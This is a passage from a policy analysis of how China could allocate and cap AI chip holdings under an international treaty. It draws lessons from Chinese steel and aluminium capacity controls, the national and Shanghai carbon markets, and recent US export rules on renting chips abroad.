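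Some small private mills melted scrap in induction furnaces, which heat metal electrically but remove few impurities, so the steel was poor. The furnaces were illegal, and much of their output never appeared in official statistics. In 2017 the government closed them all and put their capacity at about 140 million tonnes, nearly as much as the whole five-year target. The owners got no credit for closing them. The *2018年钢铁化解过剩产能工作要点* (2018), the next year's work plan for cutting excess steel capacity, tells officials to stop the furnaces from coming back.

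Smuggled chips resemble the hidden furnaces. Most of the furnaces belonged to private companies, and a hidden stock of that size survived for years in an industry that officials were watching closely. But a mill owner who declared an induction furnace could only lose it, whereas an amnesty would let the owners of smuggled chips keep them.

### One tonne in, more than one tonne out

A steel company that wants a new furnace has to close old ones. Under the 2018 version of the capacity replacement rules, *钢铁行业产能置换实施办法*, a company in the regions around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou had to close at least 1.25 tonnes of capacity for every tonne it built. Elsewhere it had to close more than it built, with no fixed ratio. A company that replaced its converters, the usual steelmaking furnaces, with cleaner electric ones could do so tonne for tonne. A province that had missed its target for total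 steel capacity could not receive capacity from another.

The same method could slowly shrink a stock of chips without taking any from their owners. At a replacement ratio of 1.25 to 1, a company that retired 10,000 H100-equivalents could install 8,000 new ones. If it replaced all its chips over five years, its stock would fall by a fifth. Beijing could also favour domestic chips, as it favoured electric furnaces, by letting companies replace them one for one.

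The rules include a table for converting different furnaces into tonnes, much as analysts convert chips into H100-equivalents. Only furnaces on the 2016 lists, or legally built since, could be traded in. Officials excluded induction furnaces, capacity whose owners had already taken compensation, and furnaces dismantled before the swap was confirmed. The later version of the rules also excludes capacity from bankrupt "zombie" companies that have not been restructured or wound up. These exclusions suggest that companies had tried to trade in such capacity, or that officials expected them to.

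Even so, in August 2024 MIIT stopped accepting new replacement plans and admitted that enforcement had been weak. By then steel demand was falling and the industry had too much capacity again.

### Aluminium

China's ceiling on aluminium smelting capacity is the closest thing it has to a fixed national stock. In 2017 the government began closing smelters that companies had built without approval. It set the ceiling at the legal capacity that remained, about 45 million tonnes a year. Since then, a company that wants to build a new smelter has had to close an old one or buy the right to build from a company that has closed one, which can be in another province.

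Private companies bore most of the first cuts. Shandong ordered China Hongqiao, a private company and then the world's largest aluminium producer, to close 2.68 million tonnes of capacity. The surviving smelters did very well, because demand kept growing and nobody could add capacity, which made legal smelters scarce. Hongqiao later arranged to move about 2 million tonnes of capacity from coal-burning Shandong to Yunnan, in the south-west, for the hydropower, though Yunnan has repeatedly cut the smelters' power in dry seasons. The ceiling therefore changed where the industry operated but not its total size.

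Unlike the steel limits, the aluminium ceiling held even when production came close to it, at about 44 million tonnes in 2024. The most likely reason is that existing producers wanted it to, because it kept competitors out and prices up. Alibaba or China Mobile might support a cap on chips for the same reasons, and would then have an interest in reporting companies that cheated. Newer developers would have to buy part of the allocation from existing holders, as new aluminium producers do.

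Smelters are also very hard to hide. Making a tonne of aluminium takes about 13,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity, so a smelter that makes a million tonnes a year draws about 1.5 gigawatts continuously. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, enough to train a very large model, draws less than a tenth of that.

### Where chips differ

Moving steel or aluminium capacity means demolishing a plant in one province and building another elsewhere, which takes years, but a truck can move a rack of chips overnight. Two provinces could show inspectors the same servers a week apart, or a province over its limit could lend some to a neighbour until the count was over. Officials would need to count everywhere on the same day or check serial numbers, which steel inspectors never had to do. Mobility also weakens the case for provincial totals. If the allowance belonged to the company that owns or uses the chips, their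 location on the day of the count would not matter.

Chips would be easier to ration than energy in one respect, because Beijing could reach most of the country's AI chips through a few dozen large holders, while millions of factories, shops and homes use energy. Beijing would therefore depend much less on city officials who cannot check what factories tell them.

The largest difference from a cap on computing power is that China could miss its energy and carbon targets without breaking a promise to another country that was monitoring its total. China cut carbon intensity by 12 percent instead of 18, which left emissions about 7 percent above what the target implied for an economy of that size. Exceeding the September 2026 stock of computing power by the same percentage would add about 190,000 H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI's estimate of all the computing power Huawei produced in 2024.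 If the NDRC expected provinces to do no better with chips, it would have to distribute only about 93 percent of the national allowance and keep the rest in reserve.

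## Giving allowances to firms: the national carbon market

Beijing could avoid many of the problems with provincial totals by giving allowances directly to companies. It already does this in the national carbon market, which opened in July 2021. After each year, a company has to hand over, or "surrender", one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emitted. A company that runs short buys allowances from one that has some left.

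### Who issues the allowances

The Ministry of Ecology and Environment writes the rules, and provincial environment departments apply them. Under the Chinese government's plan for power stations in 2023 and 2024, *2023、2024年度全国碳排放权交易发电行业配额总量和分配方案*, each province lists the companies covered and gives them an advance equal to 70 percent of their verified emissions in the previous year. Once the province has verified the current year's figures, it calculates the final allowance and issues the rest or takes back the excess. The ministry has since cut the advance to 50 percent, according to the Yicai Research Institute's September 2026 report on carbon markets.

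The market covered only power stations until 2025, when the ministry added steel, cement and aluminium smelting. By 2026 it covered 3,680 companies and about 8.3 billion tonnes of emissions (闫, *China's carbon market expands as annual trading volume hits record high*, 2026), more than 65 percent of the national total. Petrochemicals and chemicals are next, which would raise the share to about 80 percent (Xinhua, *China's national carbon emissions market sees trading volume top 930 mln tonnes*, 2026). Data centres are not on the national list of covered sectors.

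### The formula

All the allowances are free. The ministry sets a benchmark, a standard amount of carbon dioxide per unit of output, and each company gets the benchmark multiplied by what it produced. For a coal-fired generating unit the formula is:

allowance = electricity × electricity benchmark × load correction + heat × heat benchmark

The second part covers units that also sell steam or hot water. Coal plants burn more fuel per unit of electricity at low load, so the load correction gives more allowances to units that run well below capacity to balance wind and solar power. If F is the unit's average output as a share of its capacity, the correction for a conventional coal unit is 1.015^(16 − 20F) when F is below 65 percent, and 1 otherwise. A unit running at half load therefore has a correction of 1.015^6, which gives it about 9 percent more allowances per megawatt-hour (MWh).

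Under this rule, a unit at 64 percent load gets nearly 5 percent more allowances per MWh than one at 66 percent, so an operator just above the threshold gains by running a little less. The ministry's July 2026 draft lowered the threshold to 50 percent, according to Sxcoal's *China tightens carbon market rules, cuts free quotas for power sector*.

The electricity benchmark also depends on the type of unit. For 2024 it was 0.7910 tonnes per MWh for large conventional coal units, 0.8049 for smaller ones, 0.8244 for units burning waste coal and similar fuels, and 0.3288 for gas. So the least efficient coal units get the most allowances for the same electricity.

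Suppose a coal plant that sells no heat produces 10 million MWh in a year, and its benchmark is 0.80 tonnes per MWh. It receives 8.0 million allowances. If it emits 0.85 tonnes per MWh, it owes 8.5 million and must buy the other 0.5 million. At the average October 2026 price of 94.75 yuan, they cost about 47 million yuan.

If the plant produces 12 million MWh instead, its allowance grows to 9.6 million tonnes. It emits 10.2 million tonnes and has to buy allowances for the other 0.6 million. The extra 2 million MWh adds 1.7 million tonnes of emissions, and the government issues 1.6 million new allowances to cover most of them. Each additional MWh costs the plant under 5 yuan in allowances. If its allowance stayed at 8.0 million tonnes, each would cost about 80 yuan.

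The market thus pushes a plant to burn less coal per MWh but hardly discourages it from producing more. It also doesn't fix a total in advance. The provinces add up the allowances due to their companies, and the ministry adds up the provincial figures, so the national total is known only after the year is over. Under a treaty cap on computing power, the total would have to be fixed first.

Hardship rules also increase the total number of allowances. If a power company's allowance comes to less than 80 percent of its emissions, the province issues enough extra to bring it up to 80 percent. For gas units, the province covers the whole deficit. These extra allowances don't reduce any other company's share, so a province has little reason to be strict with its own power stations, apart from the carbon targets it now has to meet. Under a fixed cap, relief for one company would have to come out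 of a reserve or other companies' shares.

### The plan for a real cap

In 2025 the State Council said it would gradually turn the market into a cap-and-trade system, in which the government sets the total supply of allowances before dividing it (S&P Global). That August the Party leadership and the State Council issued a guideline under which the market should cover all the main industrial emitters by 2027 and largely have total caps and a mix of free and paid allowances by 2030 (Caixin's *Energy Insider*, 2025). The caps are to start in 2027 (Gas Processing News' *China's carbon market to introduce absolute emissions caps from 2027*, 2025), but only in "eligible sectors" (Climate Cooperation China).

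By late 2026 the government had not started either change. The ministry's September plan still gives all four industries free allowances based on emissions per unit of output, though the ministry describes the plan as groundwork for paid allowances (Xinhua). The current five-year plan for the environment sets the market a target of cutting emissions per unit of product by about 3 percent, which also does not limit total emissions. The ministry has tightened the benchmarks very slowly. Its July draft cut the overall power benchmark by 0.35 percent for 2025 and by another 0.35 percent for 2026.

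To reach a given total with benchmarks alone, officials would have to forecast output accurately. The International Energy Agency (IEA) modelled three reforms of the market (much tighter benchmarks, partial auctions and a true cap) and could set all three to the same path for power-sector emissions because it knew how much electricity its model would produce. Officials' forecasts of electricity output might be wrong by a few percent a year. China's AI computing capacity grew by 177 percent in the year to June 2026, so a benchmark based on a forecast of AI output could miss a treaty total by a wide margin.

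When companies' claims add up to more than the cap, a common remedy is to scale them all down by the same proportion. If companies are together due 100 units under the benchmark and the cap is 90, each gets 90 percent of its claim. The European Union has such a correction factor. It keeps the total within the cap, but it also lets a company take allowances from its competitors by raising its own output.

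### Compliance, prices and hoarding

Companies surrendered about 99.5 percent of the allowances they owed for 2019 and 2020, the first period the market covered. The most recent rate was a record high, according to analysts cited in 中财网's *碳市场大会落地扩围 CEA价格高位企稳迎新机遇* (2026). The early rate was probably high because the obligation was small for most companies and state-owned groups run most of China's coal power. Fines can't explain it. Until 2024 a company that missed the deadline risked a fine of only 20,000 to 30,000 yuan, according to China Daily's *Strict penalties show country’s commitment to emissions cuts* (2026), while the plant in the example would have had to spend 47 million yuan on allowances.

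The penalties are now serious. Since August 2026, a company that misses the deadline is immediately fined 1 to 5 million yuan. If it misses a second deadline, it pays five to ten times the market value of the missing allowances, roughly 240 to 470 million yuan for the example plant, and regulators can stop its production. Beijing would probably need fines this large for chips, because private AI developers have more to gain from cheating than a state power company, and their managers' careers don't depend on the Party.

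Companies traded a record 235 million tonnes of allowances in 2025, worth 14.63 billion yuan. That is under 3 percent of the emissions the market covers. Trading is also very uneven over the year, because the deadline for surrendering allowances is at the end of December. Companies traded only 6.5 million tonnes in the first quarter of 2025, according to DICP's *2025年全国碳市场交易数据分析及各季度运行报告* (2026), but 52 million tonnes in October 2026 alone, according to the Yicai Research Institute's November 2026 report. An AI developer that needed more chips in March could not rely on a market like this. Banks and brokers, which might trade all year, are due to join in the first half of 2027.

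Prices have depended heavily on the rules for keeping unused allowances. Many power companies held on to their surplus because they expected prices to rise, which left buyers short. So the ministry limited how much a company could carry over into 2025:

maximum carry-over = 10,000 tonnes + 1.5 × net sales in 2024 and 2025

Under the carry-over rule, a company with a surplus of 1 million allowances could keep only 10,000 if it sold none, but could keep the remaining 604,000 if it sold 396,000. It therefore had to sell about 40 percent of its surplus to avoid losing any. The average price fell from 96.02 yuan in 2024 to 62.36 in 2025, and LSEG's *H1 2026 China ETS Supply, Demand & Price Update* attributes the drop to this rule. The ministry's September 2026 plan ends carry-over, so companies will presumably have to sell the allowances they don't need or lose them. The price had already returned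 to between 92 and 100 yuan in August as supply tightened.

Carry-over would matter even more for a cap on computing time. If developers could save unused hours for several years, one could use all its saved hours on a single very large training run, and China's use that year could exceed the treaty limit. Beijing would therefore need allowances that expire. A cap on chips held wouldn't have this problem, because running a chip doesn't use up the allowance.

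### Falsified data in 2022

In March 2022 the ministry publicly named four consulting, testing and verification companies over false or careless work on power companies' emissions data. One consultancy had altered laboratory reports and told power companies to send in fake coal samples. A plant that had no laboratory test of its coal's carbon content had to use a high default value, so a forged test could cut its reported emissions without any change at the plant.

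The ministry has since asked for more evidence, and the official work plan for adding steel, cement and aluminium requires companies to file proof of the key figures every month. The cheating in 2022 involved a number that only a laboratory could check, whereas a plant's electricity sales were easy to check. Chips are easier to check than coal because an inspector can count them. But a benchmark for AI would also need a figure for output, which would come mainly from the companies themselves.

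### Data centres in the city markets

Several cities and provinces ran their own carbon markets before the national one opened, and some of them do cover data centres. Beijing uses a benchmark for them under its 2026 allocation rules. The Guangdong Department of Ecology and Environment's *广东省2025年度碳排放配额分配方案* (2026) lists them among eight covered industries.

Shanghai's formula is the closest thing China has to a benchmark for computing. The city's draft plan for 2026 sets a data centre's basic allowance at 5.60 tonnes for every 10,000 kilowatt-hours its computing equipment uses, and issues 92 percent of it free. A centre whose servers use 100 million kilowatt-hours a year would have a basic allowance of 56,000 tonnes and receive 51,520. It would have to buy the rest, cut its emissions, or use a limited number of carbon credits. The plan covers centres that emit at least 10,000 tonnes a year.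 At the benchmark rate, that threshold corresponds to an average computing load of about 2 megawatts, or some 1,500 H100s.

The formula rewards a centre for using less electricity on cooling, because cooling adds to its emissions but not to its allowance. It gives the centre no reason to compute less, because the centre still receives allowances for the electricity used by a server that runs all night doing nothing useful.

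Shanghai, unlike the national market, also sets a total. For 2026 it is 80 million tonnes, including a reserve, the same as in the Shanghai Municipal Bureau of Ecology and Environment's *上海市2025年度碳排放配额分配方案*. The draft treats petrochemical companies most strictly. Each would have a basic allowance equal to its 2025 emissions and receive 92 percent of it free. The city would lower the basic allowance in later years, so a company could not get a larger one by producing more. This method, called grandfathering, bases allowances on past use, and a planner could use it almost unchanged to divide a fixed stock of chips.

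Some of the smaller rules would also be useful for chips. A company that shuts down or leaves Shanghai has to return its advance allowances, and one that operates for fewer than 92 days in the year gets none. The equivalent would be to take back the allowance of a data centre that stood idle for nine months.

### Cap-and-trade for AI

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) is the fullest proposal to apply such a market to AI. Bornstein and Bedi want to cut emissions from AI and help universities and small companies compete, and they do not discuss an arms-control treaty. A governing body would give large AI companies free "AI Allowances", amounts of electric power they may use to run models for customers. Training would be exempt because Bornstein and Bedi think limiting it would damage research too much. Companies could sell unused allowances or save them for later years.

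Each company's allowance would be:

allowance = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the number of operations (FLOP) the company performs, and the benchmark is the electricity allowed per operation. The assistance factor is normally 1, but the governing body could lower it, for example to punish a violation. A company whose chips use less electricity per operation than the benchmark would have allowances left to sell.

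The paper offers a proof that companies would compute less under this system. In the proof, a company chooses how much computing, x, to use. More computing reduces its AI model's errors, which are proportional to 1/x^k, where k is a positive number, but each unit costs a. The best choice is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). If the company can also buy or sell allowances at price b per unit, each unit of computing in effect costs a + b, and the best choice falls to (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)). With k = 1 and both a and b at 0.01, computing falls from 10 units to about 7.1.

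The proof takes the company's allowance as fixed, but in the paper's own formula the allowance grows with the company's computing. Suppose each unit of computing earns m units of allowance. Using one more unit then costs a + b(1 − m). A company that exactly meets the benchmark has m = 1, so it pays nothing extra and uses 10 units, as it would with no market. A company that beats the benchmark, with m = 1.2, uses more, about 11.2 units. Basing allowances on an average of past years, as the European Union does, would weaken this effect but not remove it.

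Like China's national market, the scheme doesn't fix the total, even though the paper defines cap-and-trade as a system in which the allowances cap emissions. It would also leave out training, the use of computing power that most worries supporters of a treaty. Plan A's permits avoid both problems because governments would first set the number of chips and then auction the permits.

### What would count as output?

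A tonne of steel from one mill is much like a tonne from another, but AI developers have no comparable unit of output.

Bornstein and Bedi measure output by operations performed, but operations are an input. Under a cap on computing power, the formula would give the most computing power to whoever used the most. Shanghai's measure, the electricity used by servers, has the same problem and also gives more to owners of chips that need more electricity for the same work.

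Tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, are closer to a product. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that a query of 750 tokens takes about 8 × 10^14 operations, or roughly 10^12 per token, on a model with half a trillion parameters (the numbers a developer adjusts in training). A company serving a trillion tokens a day with such a model would need about 12,500 H100s running at full speed. With a model a tenth of the size, it would need about 1,250. Under a single benchmark for all tokens, the company with the small model would receive ten times the computing power it needed, though its answers would probably be worse. It could also increase its allowance by having its model write needlessly long answers.

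Officials could set separate benchmarks for models of different sizes, as they do for four types of generating unit. Companies would then argue about which class their models belonged in, and a developer might make a model slightly larger to qualify for a more generous benchmark.

Revenue is harder to inflate than tokens, and tax officials already check it. But allocating by revenue would penalize developers such as DeepSeek that let anyone download their models for free. A large platform could also inflate its AI unit's revenue by having its own shopping or video business pay the unit more.

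None of these measures works well for training. A training run produces one model, and its quality becomes clear only after the computing is done. Officials could reward scores on standard tests, but developers would soon train their models to pass those tests. A benchmark therefore makes sense at most for companies that run finished models for customers. Beijing would have to divide computing power for training another way, such as by past holdings, auctions or direct assignment.

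### Who gains from each method

| Method | What decides a company's share | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering | Past holdings or use | Large platforms, owners of half-empty data centres | New developers |
| Benchmark | Output × standard rate | Efficient and fast-growing companies | Users of weaker chips, unless they get their own benchmark |
| Auction | The highest bids | The treasury, companies with a lot of cash | Universities, small developers |

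Grandfathering is the easiest method to introduce. When steel, cement and aluminium joined the carbon market, the ministry gave each company allowances equal to its verified emissions for the first year, so no company ran short or had much reason to resist. The ministry began to apply benchmarks a year later. China could start chip allowances the same way, using the 2025 census as the record of past holdings.

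A benchmark based on work done per chip would favour companies with Nvidia chips and good engineers over state-funded data centres that have to buy Ascends. Beijing would be unlikely to accept that. The carbon market already gives inefficient coal units a more generous benchmark, and domestic chips would almost certainly get one too.

At October's price, the free carbon allowances for 8.3 billion tonnes are worth nearly 800 billion yuan a year. If chip permits were scarce, free ones would similarly enrich whoever held them, which is the "scarcity rent" that critics of Plan A complain about. An auction would give that value to the state instead. But Alibaba and the state telecom operators could outbid almost everyone else, so Beijing would have to reserve some permits for universities and small companies.

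More than five years after the carbon market opened, the national government has not yet sold an allowance. *Gradual phase-in of ETS auctions offers best route* (Carbon Pulse, 2026) describes a modelling study that recommends introducing auctions slowly, since rapid changes could destabilise prices and threaten the power supply. Beijing would probably be just as cautious with chips and give out most allowances free at first.

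China could still auction the growth in supply. Shanghai has done this with cars for decades. The city auctions a limited number of new licence plates every month, and people who already have a plate keep it.

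## Treating the chips that private companies already hold

Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance would want to keep the chips they had on the day a cap took effect, just as drivers who already had licence plates kept them when Shanghai began to auction plates. Officials would find it hard to judge what that concession was worth, because the companies disclose very little about their chips.

### What the companies hold and rent

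An AI developer can own chips, rent them from another company in China, or rent them in a data centre abroad. Chinese officials can count any chip in China, whoever owns it, but they would learn about chips rented abroad only from contracts.

None of the large developers regularly publishes a count of its AI chips. Everlyn and colleagues note that ByteDance, the biggest tenant of China's data centres, files no annual report with American regulators, and that published estimates of the country's total data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their own estimate is more than 24 gigawatts. ByteDance's fifth of that would be nearly 5 gigawatts, enough to power more H100s than the official national total. Much of that capacity must therefore be used for ordinary servers or weaker chips, or not yet be in use, so data-centre capacity is a poor guide to how many AI chips a company has.

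Most estimates of individual companies' chip holdings are old. The research firm Omdia estimated that ByteDance and Tencent each ordered about 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, including H20s. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model that year. In January 2025, the research company SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation.

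The newest figures come from American export records, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November with *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Sellers had asked to ship 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and US officials approved 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026. Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Temsilciler Meclisi, Çin'e yapay zeka çipi ihracatına yönelik lisans bilgilerini yayımladı* (2026), a Turkish news report, lists the requests by customer. These requests show how many chips the companies wanted, but only a small part of them arrived.

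| Company | Evidence on its chips | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Its unit T-Head has sold about 470,000 chips; sellers sought licences for 948,950 American ones and got 75,000 | T-Head may have sold some to others; few licensed chips arrived |
| Tencent | About 230,000 Nvidia chips ordered in 2024; licences for 150,000 more | The orders include slow H20s |
| ByteDance | About 230,000 Nvidia chips ordered in 2024; perhaps the Ulanqab site, with 123,000 H100-equivalents | Epoch AI marks the link to Ulanqab as speculative |
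| Baidu | Its unit Kunlunxin has sold about 200,000 chips; licences for 43,000 American ones | The average Kunlunxin chip is about an eighth of an H100 |
| DeepSeek | About 50,000 Nvidia chips in January 2025 | Nearly two years old |
| Moonshot | No reliable count; rents abroad | |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | No reliable count; trains partly on Ascend chips | |

The figures in this table can't be meaningfully added together because they mix orders, sales and licences. An official setting allowances would need the registry data and each company's invoices.

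Zakaria estimates that Chinese companies use about a million H100-equivalents abroad. That would be 28 percent of all the computing power they use, if the official September figure covers the rest. In October, ServerNews (2026), a Russian site that cites the *South China Morning Post*, reported a forecast that capacity abroad would reach 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. That forecast predates the new American rule on renting.

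### What they plan to spend

Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) projected that Chinese capital spending on AI would double in 2026 to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) and pass 1.2 trillion yuan in 2027. It still put the Chinese build-out at only 15 to 20 percent of American investment.

Chan told Congress in April that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion over three years. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance had budgeted 160 billion yuan for 2026, about half of it for AI chips. Both plans may have changed since. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in November that the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data centres.

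The start-ups have far less money. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying "We simply can't afford to train the largest models" and puts the revenue of China's AI labs at under 8 percent of the industry's spending. A lack of cash therefore limits the start-ups even without a cap.

### How Beijing already rations Nvidia chips

Since 2025, the Chinese government has been deciding which companies may buy which foreign chips, mostly through window guidance. Officials gave these instructions privately, so companies had no published rule to appeal against. The H200 case is the closest thing yet to a company-by-company chip allowance.

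The United States acted first. In January 2026 a Bureau of Industry and Security rule ended the presumption that sales of H200-class chips to China would be refused and began case-by-case review (BIS 2026). The rule covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100, so its total processing performance is about 15,800.

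Reuters reported the same month that Beijing had conditionally approved purchases by ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, and that the NDRC was still settling the conditions. But no chips had arrived by May, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). In July Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy some H200s if they explained how many they needed and why. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports that the total might be under 200,000. That was less than half of what the companies had asked for, according to Zafar's *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (2026). Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" without giving up on self-sufficiency.

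ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s that summer. To protect domestic chipmakers, Beijing wanted them to keep the rest of their licensed chips outside the mainland, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Regulators said the companies could ship them to Hong Kong. But Hong Kong can't power them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

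Sellers sought licences for 3.4 million chips, Washington approved 879,000, Beijing considered fewer than 200,000, and the big internet companies probably received some tens of thousands. Companies had good reason to ask for too many, since a request cost almost nothing. If the chips requested for Alibaba were all H200s, they alone came to more than a third of China's official computing power in September 2026, though several sellers may have applied for the same order. Under a cap, officials who asked companies what they needed would get equally inflated answers. They could discourage this by charging a deposit, or by taking back any allowance that a company left unused for a few months.

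Beijing also showed that it would attach conditions to companies' chips after talking to each company in private. This would be an easy way to run a cap at home but very hard to explain to a treaty partner, who would see neither the list of companies nor the reasons.

### The American rule on renting abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not import Nvidia's best chips could rent them in Malaysia or Singapore. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) had warned in August, in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, that Washington could close this route. The Bureau of Industry and Security did so in November, and says its aim was to align the controls on remote access with those on physical shipments.

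Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out how the rule works. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Hong Kong or Macau. A Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance counts as Chinese because its ultimate parent is. "Significant" means a combined processing performance above 12 million:

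12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 per H100 ≈ 760 H100s

Chinese companies would need about 1,300 data centres, each just under the threshold, to rent a million H100s without a licence. Operators could not avoid the rule by splitting one large cluster among several sites, because it adds together data centres that are linked to work as a unit. The rule also covers chips already in place. An operator that was serving Chinese customers above the threshold before 19 November has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The law firm calls some of the government's claims about these older arrangements contestable, so operators may challenge them.

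The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, for all customers except American companies. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products people see. ByteDance runs some of the world's largest recommender systems, so it would have an obvious reason to say its clusters are used for them.

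The effects came quickly. According to the Reuters report *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance to shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), Z.ai had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot warned that without capacity abroad, the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 but may now move up to half its Nvidia budget to domestic suppliers, mainly Huawei. It may also buy more from Enflame, a chipmaker it backs. Alibaba is moving money to its own T-Head chips, and ByteDance is moving money to its own designs and to chips from Huawei and Cambricon.

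Chinese cloud companies may struggle to spend the money because domestic factories cannot meet the demand for chips, and the same American rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to have chips made by TSMC or Samsung. Reuters' sources expect the companies' total AI investment to slow, so Rhodium's September forecast for 2027 now looks too high.

Allowances under a cap might depend on past use. If Beijing took 2027 as its base year, Moonshot's recorded use would be low because it had just lost its chips. An average over several years would be fairer to the company.

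### Whose allowance covers a cluster in Malaysia?

Suppose a Malaysian company owns 20,000 H100s in Johor and rents them to ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary. A treaty could count the chips toward the total for Malaysia, where they are located, Singapore, where the subsidiary is registered, or China, where ByteDance has its headquarters.

Counting the chips in Malaysia toward Malaysia's total is the simplest option. Inspectors can count them there, and the NDRC has always counted energy where factories use it. But the chips would then escape China's cap, and if Malaysia had not joined the treaty, they might not fall under any cap. Beijing tells companies to keep their best chips off the mainland under its H200 policy, so that policy would become a loophole. The treaty would have to state whether Hong Kong counts as China, as it does under American export rules.

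The American rule already treats tenants according to their ultimate parent, so it gives negotiators a model for counting the capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad against China's cap. If a treaty froze China's total at the September stock of 2.6 million H100-equivalents and then counted another million abroad, Chinese companies would have to give up 28 percent of the computing power they use. Beijing would reasonably insist on a higher cap that included the capacity abroad. Foreign operators also have more reason, so far, to show their customer records to American officials than to Chinese ones.

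The following sum would avoid both gaps and double counting:

charge to a country = chips on its territory + chips its companies rent abroad − chips that foreign companies rent there

In the example, Malaysia's charge falls by 20,000 and China's rises by 20,000. This transfer works only if both countries have joined the treaty. Short rentals are also a problem, because a developer that rents 60,000 chips for two months averages only 10,000 over the year but can train a model on all 60,000 during those months. A treaty meant to limit training should therefore charge for peak use.

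Within China, the company that rents the chips should then bear the charge. If the state absorbed it, ByteDance would gain computing power while every holder at home lost some.

### What the law allows

Officials have limited formal powers over chips that private companies own. China's Civil Code lets the state requisition movable property in emergencies such as disasters and epidemics, but requires it to return the property and pay compensation. The code's rules on permanent expropriation deal mainly with land and buildings. Neither power fits a cap that might last for decades, so Beijing would probably need a new law or a State Council regulation, such as the one it issued for the carbon market in 2024.

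In practice, officials can do a lot through informal requests, because the companies need approval to buy foreign chips, build large data centres, connect them to the grid and offer chatbots to the public. A company that refused a request about its chips would put all of these approvals at risk.

### Letting companies keep what they have

Grandfathering avoids any interruption to services, which officials would care about, because ByteDance's chatbot Doubao alone has 345 million monthly users.

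The State Council would have to authorise this method explicitly. Under China's Administrative Licensing Law, agencies that hand out rights to scarce public resources should normally use tenders or auctions, unless a law or State Council regulation provides otherwise. (A company left out of the first allocation might well make this argument, though a court would be unlikely to overrule Beijing on a treaty.)

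Companies would dispute who had held a rented chip. If Moonshot rents 5,000 chips from Alibaba Cloud, both could claim them. Giving the allowance to Alibaba would let it raise the rent or take the chips back for its own models, while giving it to Moonshot would leave Alibaba with chips it could not legally use once the lease ended. It seems sensible to give the owner the allowance but require it to renew existing leases for a few years at a similar price.

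Firms could also game the baseline date by signing leases with their own subsidiaries, and the richest firms would buy half-empty data centres for the allowances attached to them. Officials could refuse to transfer allowances in takeovers, though this would also block some useful mergers.

### Cutting everyone by the same share

If the cap were below the present stock, grandfathering alone would not meet it. A cap at the June 2026 level would require a cut of about 16 percent from the September stock of 2.6 million H100-equivalents. A company with 300,000 would have to give up roughly 47,000.

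Officials have forced private companies to close equipment before, as when Shandong ordered China Hongqiao to shut aluminium smelters. For chips, they could include the cut in each company's allowance and have the grid company disconnect sites that ignored it. Like the nearly uniform energy targets, a uniform cut would leave little room for complaints about special deals, and officials would not have to judge whose models matter more.

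It would not hurt all companies equally. A platform can give up its oldest chips with little effect, while a start-up with one cluster of new chips has nothing old to scrap. Training on a cluster that is 16 percent smaller takes about 19 percent longer, if nothing else changes. Companies could also move good chips to Hong Kong or to subsidiaries too small for the rules to cover. Officials could prevent the use of subsidiaries to avoid the rules by copying the American test and adding up everything under one ultimate parent.

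The companies would also lobby for exemptions. Each would say its work was too important to cut, and the first exemption would make the next hard to refuse. A small hardship reserve, fixed in advance, would limit how much computing power went to exemptions.

### Making companies rent out their chips

The state could require companies to offer part of their capacity to other users at a regulated price instead of taking their chips away. This is attractive when many chips are idle. If only about 20 percent are in use at any moment, as Corvino assumed, companies could share a lot of capacity without slowing their own work.

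Existing law provides no obvious basis for a general duty to lease, and the emergency powers would cover one only for a short time. Beijing could achieve most of the same effect by attaching conditions to new approvals. A company that wanted 10,000 more chips, for example, might have to offer 2,000 to outside users. Officials already require H200 buyers to explain what the chips are for and to keep most of them off the mainland, so adding a leasing condition would be a fairly small step.

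Companies could easily disguise their resistance. They would offer their slowest chips, or offer good ones only at night or in small groups without the fast links that training needs. They could cite data security to turn away a tenant, and the concern would sometimes be real, since a developer's unreleased model would be running on a competitor's machines. Or they could rent the capacity to an affiliate and report that they had met the quota. Officials would have to do a lot of work to write rules about link speed, notice and length of lease, and then check that companies followed them.

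### Buying the chips

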